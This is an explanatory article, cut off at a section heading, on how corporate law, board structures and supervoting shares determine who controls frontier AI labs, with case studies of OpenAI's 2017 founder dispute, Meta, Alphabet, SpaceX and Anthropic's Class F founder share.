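# Governance designs that prevent any single person from controlling a frontier AI lab

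## How control of an AI lab works

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Like other companies, they or their parents have shareholders, a board of directors and a chief executive. Company law and the company's charter both help determine how power is divided among them. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets a company's share classes, voting rights and purpose. Founders have a lot of freedom in writing it, and can either let one person outvote everyone else or make that impossible.

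### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's founders fought over who would control the organization. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk as its main donor. By that summer, its leaders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take billions of dollars of computing power, more than donations would cover. So Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages while defending a lawsuit from Musk, so one party to the dispute chose which ones to include.

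According to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive. In an email of September 13, he proposed a board on which his investment round would appoint four directors and the holders of common stock would elect three, at first Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, as new investors and independent directors brought the board to twelve or perhaps sixteen. The four seats would be a majority on a board of seven but only a quarter of a board of sixteen, a share he called his minimum comfort level.

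That dilution might not have happened, because under the plan a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely.

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whereas the goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would change his mind as the company got closer to it. He had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. They also told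 Altman that they could not work out why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

Both sides retold the story at a federal trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk argued that "initial control would make sense" for someone providing almost all the money, and that it would fade as investors joined (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*). He pointed to Tesla, where he said his initial majority had shrunk to about 15 percent (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making the control temporary, and that when the others asked what would happen to it if Musk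 died, he mused about passing it to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said at the time that he wanted full control because he had been burned before by not having it.

No court has settled which account is right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders agreed that it was dangerous for one person to control AI. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders disagreed about whether a promise to give up control is worth anything if it isn't in the paperwork.

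### From shareholders to the models

In an AI lab set up as an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive directs the staff, who train and run the models.

The law covers the upper levels of control, from shareholders to officers, in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board directs a corporation's business unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors act by majority vote at meetings with a quorum. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. The bylaws or the board determine how officers, including the chief executive, get and keep their posts.

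Shareholders are therefore at the top of the chain of control, but they have direct power only over who sits on the board. Open Casebook, a law textbook, notes that shareholders do not run the business, although people like to think they do. Someone with 90 percent of the votes has no legal right to tell an engineer to switch off a server. That person has to replace the directors, who then appoint a new chief executive to give the order. In practice, a phone call is usually enough, because everyone on the call knows the shareholder could get the same result through the formal process.

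In young companies, investors often hold the votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, take board seats, and use the board to influence who runs the company and whether to sell it. The founders of several AI labs set out to avoid this arrangement.

The statute sets few rules for people below the chief executive. Job descriptions, passwords and software permissions determine whether a particular engineer may copy a model or change its instructions. Directors learn about the company mostly from its officers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report.

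### Four powers, and one company that splits them

It is tempting to talk about "control" as one thing that somebody either has or lacks. At least four powers are involved:

- electing the directors
- dismissing the chief executive
- amending the charter
- commanding the AI systems

A sole owner who also runs the company and has the passwords holds all four kinds of control. A different party can hold each kind, as in Larkfield, an invented lab.

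Larkfield has 100 million ordinary votes. Moss, its retired founder, holds 40 million, two venture funds hold 22 million each, and the staff hold 16 million. A foundation owns a separate class of stock, which elects four of the seven directors under the charter. The foundation has three trustees, who decide by majority. Delaware law allows a charter to give any class of stock the right to elect its own directors.

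So two trustees, if they agree, choose most of the board. Moss's 40 million votes have no bearing on those four seats.

Only the directors, not the trustees, can dismiss Imrie, the chief executive. A dismissal takes four votes if all seven directors attend, but only three if four attend, the minimum under Delaware's default rule.

Amending the charter is harder because both the board and the shareholders must agree. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the change, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Because the majority is of all outstanding voting stock, not voting has the same effect as voting no. A class of stock also gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its own rights, so the foundation can protect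 its seats. Larkfield's charter requires two-thirds instead of a majority, so Moss, with 40 percent, can block any amendment but cannot pass one without both funds, or one fund and some of the staff. Under Delaware law, repealing the two-thirds rule also takes a two-thirds vote.

Dahl, the head of infrastructure, has the administrator's credentials for the computers that run the models. Dahl owns no shares and sits on no board. Imrie can give Dahl orders and dismiss Dahl for refusing them, but cannot log in. Until someone revokes the credentials, Dahl can make the models do things without the trustees, the directors or Moss knowing.

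### Voting control, practical control and counting heads

Voting control means having enough votes to decide shareholder matters, usually including the election of directors, without anyone else's consent. Practical control means being able to get one's way without enough votes, through staff loyalty, funding, information or control of the lab's systems.

Delaware law recognizes the second kind of control to a small extent. Its conflict-of-interest rules treat a person as a "controlling stockholder" on any of three grounds: (1) having a majority of the votes in electing the board, or in electing directors who hold most of the board's votes; (2) having a right to get a majority of the board elected; or (3) having at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder. At Larkfield, the foundation qualifies because its class alone elects four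 of the seven directors. Moss does not qualify in retirement, but might after returning as chief executive with the same 40 percent. A person with less than a third of the votes cannot qualify on the third ground, even if everyone follows that person's wishes.

Much practical control lies outside that definition. OpenAI had no shares to vote in 2017, but Musk's funding gave him serious leverage. He had given about $38 million altogether, and Brockman's notes from that November record him complaining that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash. Musk cut off the funding that year, but the others never accepted his terms. Employees and suppliers can have similar leverage. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in a lab's future profits "superstakeholders" and argues that AI labs are unusually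 dependent on them because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft got the company's dismissed chief executive reinstated within days.

One way to compare designs is by the smallest deciding group, which is the fewest people who could settle a given decision by acting together. The table gives its size for two companies, each with seven directors and Delaware's default rules. In one, a founder holds 51 percent of the votes, and in the other, nobody holds more than a very small share.

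| Decision | Founder with 51% | Dispersed shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Elect the directors | The founder | A large crowd of holders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The founder, by replacing directors who refuse | Four directors, or three at a thinly attended meeting |
| Amend the charter | The founder, plus a board majority that the founder can replace | Four directors, plus holders of most of the stock |
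| Command the systems | Whoever has the access | Whoever has the access |

When a founder holds a majority of the shareholder votes, the four directors who make up a board majority can act independently only as far as the founder allows. When shares are spread among many holders, those four directors' decisions are close to final, because organizing enough shareholders to overrule them is slow and expensive.

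The number of people needed to control a lab depends on more than the number of board seats. A charter can give one director more votes than another, so four directors may have less power than one. If the charter divides the board into three groups elected in successive years, shareholders can ordinarily remove directors early only for cause, so even a founder with a majority of the votes may need two annual meetings to replace most of them. Blocking a decision also often takes fewer people than making one. Moss can block an amendment alone but needs other people's votes to pass one.

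### Microsoft, where nobody has the votes

Microsoft, which trains its own AI models and has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, has no controlling shareholder. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists 7.43 billion shares outstanding in July 2026 and values the stock held by outsiders at $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Buying half the company at that valuation would cost at least $1.8 trillion, before any premium to persuade shareholders to sell.

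Microsoft's shareholders elected twelve directors in 2025. Each director needed a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions had no effect (Microsoft, 2025). The next election is at the annual meeting on December 8, 2026. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so the Delaware rules do not apply to it directly, but every state has an equivalent rule that puts the board in charge.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is formally easier to dismiss than a founder with a voting majority. Seven of the twelve directors could dismiss him at a full meeting, and no single shareholder could overrule them. He still has great power while he holds the job, because he directs the staff every day while the board meets only occasionally and depends on management for most of its information. He also chairs the board that supervises him, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders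 Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). A shareholder with a few hundred of the company's 7.43 billion shares has little reason to study how it governs its models.

Dispersed ownership takes away a chief executive's security of tenure. A chief executive in Nadella's position can do a great deal, but only while a majority of the board goes along with it. Whether that protects the public depends on what the board and the investors behind it want. Musk raised this doubt with the Oakland jury when he asked, "do you really want Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence?" (Michigan Public, 2026).

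### Whether one person should have control

Sutskever and Brockman argued against one-person control in 2017, saying it is foolish to build a structure in which someone could choose to become a dictator when a different structure would remove that choice. The argument applies even to a well-meaning founder, because intentions change and the temptation to keep control grows with the value of what the company has made. Over the same period, early checks such as colleagues threatening to quit get weaker. Sutskever and Brockman also thought Musk needed someone to push back on him, and wrote that Altman had done this much better than they had. Succession is another problem, because shares pass to heirs whom nobody chose for their judgment about AI. A newer worry is that capable AI could do the work that anyone seizing power has so far needed many willing people to do.

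Altman told the Oakland jury that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, as the defendant and the company's current head. The 2017 emails are better evidence because Sutskever and Brockman wrote them before the lawsuit and somewhat against their own interests.

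The case for giving someone the power to defend a company's mission is that shareholders and directors may otherwise abandon it, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it expects to recover the difference by dropping safety work. A holder of 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. Even if she dislikes the plan, her shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so refusing costs her $1,000 without stopping it. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this may cut the safety work themselves to raise the share price before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe, rightly or not, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

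A founder with a majority of the votes decides the outcome, so the founder, unlike a shareholder with 100 shares, cannot treat it as somebody else's doing. For this reason, Hart and Zingales include dual-class shares (two or more classes of stock with different votes per share) among the ways to preserve a company's mission, along with protective charter terms and boards that shareholders cannot easily replace. Founders also make the more everyday argument that research takes years and investors want results sooner, so someone has to be able to tell investors to wait.

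The argument is sound if the founder continues to care about the mission, but a founder with 51 percent could also accept the $110 a share. The argument also covers only pressure from shareholders. Even a founder with every vote needs chips and researchers, and *Amoral Drift* attributes much of the danger for AI labs to those dependencies.

Critics of one-person control worry mostly about what someone could do alone with a very capable system, while its defenders mostly want a founder to be able to prevent a takeover, a rewritten charter, or a board filled with impatient investors. Preventing these things takes fewer votes than controlling the company. In a company whose charter requires two-thirds approval for mergers and amendments, a founder with 40 percent of the votes can stop either but cannot choose the board or the chief executive. Musk's 2017 plan would have given him control first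 and blocking power later. He would have started with a majority and then, if the board ever grew to sixteen, held a quarter of the seats and an effective veto over who else could join. Sutskever and Brockman objected to the first stage, and Musk's email did not commit him to moving on to the second.

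## Supervoting shares and the founders who hold them

Under Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI, his control would have shrunk as investors joined. Supervoting shares let a founder avoid that. They carry several votes each, so a founder can sell most of a company and still outvote everyone who bought. Usually, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founder keeps Class B shares with ten. Both classes normally get the same dividends.

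Founders usually write these terms into the charter before the company first sells shares to the public. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a survey of the research by Adams and Ferreira (2026), explains why the timing matters. Since 1994, US stock exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of stock, but a company that has already listed may not reduce its existing shareholders' voting rights. Investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy shares, but if they do buy, they can't vote the terms away later because the founder has enough votes to block the change.

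### The voting arithmetic

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares in a company, and each of those shares has k votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − f, with one vote a share. The founder's share of the votes is then

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, and each of those shares has k votes while every other share has one, the founder has a majority when kf > 1 − f, which simplifies to f > 1/(k + 1). The founder therefore needs more than half of the shares at one vote per share, more than about 9.1 percent at ten votes, and more than about 4.8 percent at twenty.

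A founder loses more votes by selling supervoting shares than by selling ordinary ones. A supervoting share typically becomes an ordinary share when its owner sells it, so if it carried ten votes, the buyer gets one and the other nine disappear. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its founder holds 15 million with ten votes each while the rest have one vote each. The founder has 150 million of 235 million votes, or 63.8 percent. After selling 5 million shares, the founder has 100 million of 190 million, or 52.6 percent. After selling one million more, the founder has 90 million of 181 million, or 49.7 percent, and no longer has a majority.

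The same conversion rule can give more power to a founder who doesn't sell. If two founders each hold 6 million ten-vote shares in a company with 100 million shares, each has 28.8 percent of the votes. If one sells all 6 million, the total number of votes falls and the other's share rises to 39 percent.

When a company issues new one-vote shares to pay staff or buy other companies, it dilutes the founder's voting power. A founder with 10 million ten-vote shares out of 100 million drops to exactly half the votes if the company issues another 10 million one-vote shares. The company can avoid this by issuing nonvoting shares instead, since any number of them leaves everyone's percentage of the votes unchanged. If nonvoting shares make up a fraction n of all the stock and each of the founder's shares carries k votes, the founder needs just over (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the company for a majority. With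 half the stock nonvoting and ten votes per founder share, the founder needs about 4.5 percent.

A charter can also give a single share a fixed percentage of the vote instead of multiplying the votes each share carries. Anthropic's charter does this with its Class F share.

### Who has the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Founders with ten-vote shares control three of the companies that train frontier models. Meta builds its own models, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

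Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B is 13.5 percent of the stock but has 60.9 percent of the votes, because each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to a shareholder proposal published by PRI, a network of investors, in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If he owned all of them, he could sell about 111 million, nearly a third, before losing his majority of the votes.

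Alphabet has three classes of stock, with one vote per Class A share, ten per Class B share and none per Class C share. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists 5,438 million Class C shares, about 45 percent of all its stock. Class B is only about 7 percent of the stock but has about 59 percent of the votes. If every Class C share had one vote, Class B would have about 43 percent of the votes.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's Class B stock. Together they control 52 percent of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the vote. Both founders were among the ten nominees for director in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*.

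SpaceX's figures come from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on June 3, shortly before going public. The table's voting percentage accounts for extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

| Company | Who has a majority | Share of votes | Supervoting stock as a share of all stock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
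| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | 13.5% | Meta, PRI |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | About 52% | About 7% | Alphabet, PRI |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.3% | About 43% | SpaceX |

It takes one person to decide a director election at Meta or SpaceX, and two at Alphabet. Musk has a large majority of the votes because he owns far more of SpaceX than the other founders own of their companies. Adams and Ferreira put his economic stake at about 42 percent.

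### SpaceX's extra protections for Musk

Musk holds 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which would give him control under any ordinary charter. SpaceX's charter adds protections for his control that would still work if he sold most of his stock.

The first gives Class B holders, voting separately, the right to elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, which is five of the eight on SpaceX's board. Class A and Class B holders elect the other three together, and Musk has a majority in that vote too. The Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that Class B would keep this right as long as a single Class B share existed.

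Musk needs only a majority of the Class B shares to choose five of the eight directors, so the 9.1 percent threshold is irrelevant to control of the board. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could sell his own stake down to slightly more than 477 million shares, less than 4 percent of all SpaceX's stock, and still choose most of the board. If they sold theirs, he would need even fewer.

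The second protection is that, under the charter, only a majority vote of the Class B stock can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds about 92 percent of that stock, and the other seven directors could not dismiss him even by a unanimous vote. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that founders at other dual-class companies can usually replace a board that turns against them, but the board still has formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. That authority can matter in the days before a founder uses their votes, and people at Uber, WeWork and CBS all tried to take advantage of that interval.

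Musk can also vote shares that he has not yet earned. In January 2026, the board granted him a billion Class B shares that vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. A second grant, of about 302 million shares, depends on market values and on data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The two grants account for about a fifth of all the votes in the company, though he would have a large majority without them.

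Amending the charter is no easier, because Class B holders must approve, in a separate vote, any change to the rights of Class B stock. Class A holders have no equivalent protection. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its charter opts out of the separate class votes that Texas law would otherwise require.

The charter also covers succession, which Altman says the OpenAI founders asked Musk about in 2017. A Class B share normally converts to Class A when its owner sells it or gives it away, except in transfers to family members and some kinds of estate planning. Musk's relatives could therefore inherit ten-vote shares and, with enough of them, the power to choose the board.

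Shareholders who want to put a proposal on the ballot must hold at least $1 million of stock, or 3 percent of the voting shares, for six months. They must also solicit holders of 67 percent of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18 percent, so no one can reach 67 percent without soliciting Musk.

Before the sale, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who help run three of the largest US public pension funds, objected to the structure in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (2026). They wrote that public shareholders would take on most of the economic exposure without a proportional voice. SpaceX still raised more than $85 billion in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, in what Adams and Ferreira call the largest public offering on record.

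### What other shareholders have won at Meta

Meta has been public since 2012, so its other shareholders have had more time to push back. Their clearest success came in 2017, when the company was still called Facebook. The year before, it had proposed giving shareholders two new nonvoting shares for each share they owned. Zuckerberg could then have given away his nonvoting shares to fund his philanthropy without losing any votes. With two-thirds of the stock nonvoting, the stake he needed for a majority of the votes would have fallen from 9.1 percent of the company to 3 percent. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Zuckerberg kept the control he already had, but he still needed the larger stake to maintain it.

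Shareholders have had less success at Meta's annual meeting. In 2026, they again proposed giving every share one vote, phasing out Class B's extra votes over seven years or another period that the board could justify (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). Meta's board recommended voting against the proposal. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) argues that the current structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that the board provides strong independent oversight. Eleven of the twelve directors count as independent, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace all of them.

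Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) does not separate Class A from Class B in its vote totals, but it lists how many shares of each class took part, which allows an estimate of the Class A vote. The table excludes abstentions and subtracts all 3.42 billion Class B votes, assuming they were cast against every proposal, as the board recommended.

| 2026 proposal | In favor, all votes | In favor, without Class B |
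|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27% | 87% |
| Give every share one vote | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported the proposal for equal votes, but it failed. Even if it had passed, it would only have asked the board to act. Outside shareholders were also outvoted in the election of directors. Assuming all the Class B votes went to the board's nominees, holders of about 56 percent of the other votes cast withheld support from John Elkann, the head of the investment company Exor, but he still won his seat.

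The lower half of the table weakens the case that equal voting would make AI companies safer. By this estimate, both AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, and the child-safety proposal would have failed by about eight to one. Taking away his extra votes would have left these decisions to investors who mostly agreed with him. Those investors were not necessarily indifferent to the problems, since some may have thought the requested reports were pointless.

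The backers of the child-safety proposal held over $800 million of Meta's stock. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, argued that the company faced growing legal risk, citing a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against it in March and more than 2,000 pending cases.

Three months after the vote, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle a child-safety lawsuit by 29 state attorneys general, according to Hong's *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives a total of up to $18 billion across several lawsuits, with up to $16.7 billion for the main one. Under the deal, Meta must also limit how long young people can scroll and stop them from switching off some safety settings without a parent's consent.

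State officials, not shareholders, won that settlement. Their powers do not depend on owning stock, so Zuckerberg's votes could not overrule them. The settlement changed what Meta must do for young users but left him in control of everything else at the company. Spread over ten years, the $17.1 billion comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

Shareholders have also won money in court, but much less. Zuckerberg and other current and former directors agreed to pay $190 million to settle claims that they failed to prevent repeated privacy violations, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The directors' insurance covers the payment, which equals about eight hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement also requires new board policies on insider trading, directors' conduct and whistleblower protection.

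### What happens when votes and money come apart

Economists distinguish between voting rights and cash-flow rights, which are claims on a company's profits. With ordinary shares, a shareholder has the same proportion of each. Supervoting shares let a founder hold most of the voting rights with only a small part of the cash-flow rights.

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2019 that controllers become more dangerous to other shareholders as their own stakes shrink. Suppose a founder can push through a deal that costs the company $1 billion but brings the founder $100 million personally. A founder who owns 13.5 percent of the stock would lose more than that on those shares, $135 million, while one who owns 5 percent would lose only $50 million and come out $50 million ahead. Issuing nonvoting stock or giving founders' shares more votes lets a founder keep control with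 a smaller stake, which makes such deals more tempting.

In an AI lab, the private benefit to a founder might be deciding how a very capable system behaves, or who gets to use it, rather than money. Musk gave an example in 2025, when he was asking for more control at Tesla, which has only one class of stock. Adams and Ferreira quote him as saying, "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted." It's hard to say how large a financial loss would outweigh a motive like that.

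The best-known test of how supervoting shares affect company value is by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, who built the first comprehensive data set of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the cash-flow rights. In roughly four in ten companies, insiders had most of the votes but less than half of the cash-flow rights. Among these dual-class companies, value relative to assets was higher when insiders had larger cash-flow rights and lower when they had more votes.

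That fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, but the result about votes is shaky. Founders choose whether to have supervoting shares, and companies that have them may differ in other ways that affect value. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick tried to correct for this with facts about each company when it listed, such as whether it was named after a person, which they thought might predict dual-class stock without affecting value directly. After the correction, the effect of votes almost vanished, while the effect of cash-flow rights mostly survived. Adams and Ferreira doubt the reasoning about names, because a company named after its founder is more likely to have the founder or the family still involved, and that can affect value too.

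Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie compared 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 by the ratio of insiders' votes to their cash-flow rights. Where the ratio was higher, chief executives were paid more, outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less, the share price reacted worse to acquisitions, and large investments did less for shareholders. This is what one would expect if controllers were spending other people's money. But the study shows only correlations, and a high ratio can come from a small economic stake as easily as from a lot of votes.

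Many of the companies in these studies were family businesses and media groups. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found that the new dual-class companies tend to be founder-led technology firms backed by venture capital. They found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others, though an older study of listings from the 1990s had found slightly less turnover at dual-class companies. Adams and Ferreira consider the overall evidence on company value inconclusive, as they did in a 2008 survey.

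Ferreira has also helped develop a theory in which separating voting rights from financial stakes makes it easier to replace a founder. In a company with ordinary shares, a more capable manager who wants control has to buy a large block of stock from the founder. The founder knows more about what that stock is worth and holds out for a higher price, so the deal may collapse. If votes can be transferred separately, the founder can hand over control and keep the stock, which then gains value under better management.

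The simplest version of the theory assumes both sides care only about the company's value, which doesn't fit a founder who thinks nobody else should run an AI lab. SpaceX's conversion rule also makes it hard for Musk to sell his votes without selling the shares, because even a binding agreement to give someone else control of a Class B share's votes normally converts the share into one with a single vote.

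### Why good returns do not show that control is limited

Dual-class listings have become much more common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks US listings, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that went public in 2025, or 41 percent, up from 25 out of 380, or 7 percent, in 2000. Among technology companies, the 2025 share was 48 percent. Adams and Ferreira, who leave out some types of company that Ritter includes, put the overall 2025 share at about 35 percent.

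The shares have done fairly well. In Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, the average three-year return after the first day of trading, for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024, looks like this:

| Type of company | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| Other | 22.9% | 17.0% |
| All | 29.5% | 18.0% |

Dual-class technology companies beat the overall stock market by about 14 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed it by about 15. Timing may explain part of that gap, because about a fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 and 2000, just before the dot-com crash, compared with about an eighth of the dual-class ones.

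*The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), by the index company MSCI, is less favorable. It finds that companies that listed with unequal votes since 2011 have had lower average returns than those with more equal votes. At some point, 79 percent of the companies with several share classes fell more than 70 percent from a peak, compared with 50 percent of companies with one class. MSCI covers a shorter and more recent period than Ritter, and its sample is clearly different, with unequal voting in 71 percent of the listings it counted for 2021, where Ritter finds dual-class stock in 33 percent. Several other studies find that any advantage of dual-class stock fades as companies age, which is a common argument for giving supervoting shares an expiry date.

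Even if Ritter's more favorable numbers are the better guide, they measure only how a company's decisions turned out financially and don't show that anyone could have stopped the founder from making them. If SpaceX's shares doubled in price, Class A holders would still be unable to dismiss Musk.

Stock returns can also fail to show the cost of founder control, because the share price may already reflect it. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under ordinary voting, but investors expect its founder to waste $10 of that. They pay $90 and earn a normal return on it. The founder still wastes the money, but the loss falls on whoever sold the shares at the lower price. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found no reliable difference in returns for dual-class companies and concluded that the market had already priced in the voting structure.

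Stock returns don't measure how a company affects people who own no stock, except where it has to pay for harming them or expects to. Zuckerberg's decisions affected Instagram's young users for years before Meta agreed to the 2026 settlement. The worst outcomes that critics of one-person control worry about in frontier AI are rare or have never happened, so three years of share prices contain almost no information about them.

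## Founders who must vote together

Supervoting shares usually belong to individuals. At Alphabet, Page and Brin together hold a majority of the votes, but each votes his own shares and can sell them. Anthropic's founders put their extra votes into a single share that they can vote only as a group, so no founder owns or can sell a controlling vote.

### Founder LLC and the Class F share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its founders had set up a limited liability company, Founder LLC, to hold one share of a new class, Class F. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. It has no economic rights, so it earns no dividends. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the same terms from the final prospectus.

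Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. None of them had extra votes before. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change ahead of the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

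The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and together have 49.9 percent of the vote, however many exist. The Class F share therefore has about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote (0.501 divided by 0.499). If there are 10 billion Class A votes, it has 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, its votes double too. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Founder LLC therefore keeps the same percentage of the vote when the company issues stock, unlike a founder with ten-vote shares.

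The founders also need very little stock to control the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 1.7 billion, or about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of Anthropic. With ordinary ten-vote shares, a 2 percent stake would carry only about 17 percent of the votes. A founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98 percent of their stock. If all seven did that, they would control the general vote with about 0.2 percent of the company.

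### How a vote works

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders have to vote on a nominee for director. The founders first vote among themselves. If a majority of the continuing founders (those still in the group) agree, Founder LLC casts its entire 50.1 percent of the vote their way. A nominee they support then wins even if every Class A holder is opposed. Founder LLC casts the same 50.1 percent whether the founders split four to three or are unanimous.

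If no majority of founders can agree, the Class F share copies the Class A vote. Say a fraction p of the Class A votes favor the nominee. The nominee's total is then

0.501p + 0.499p = p

If Class A holders split 60 to 40, the final result is also 60 to 40, as though the Class F share did not exist.

A deadlocked share copies the Class A vote instead of abstaining. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no on a charter amendment, so a deadlock would block any amendment, even one with every Class A vote in favor.

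Founders as well as outsiders would decide after a deadlock, because the founders' own stock makes up more than a tenth of Class A. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities. If other founders kept the votes on stock they gave away, their gifts would reduce their wealth more than their influence.

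Amazon and Google would have no say in a deadlock because Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic and Google's 13.4 percent stake are Class N stock, which has no general voting rights. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A stock, which the buyer could vote.

### What the founders' vote can decide

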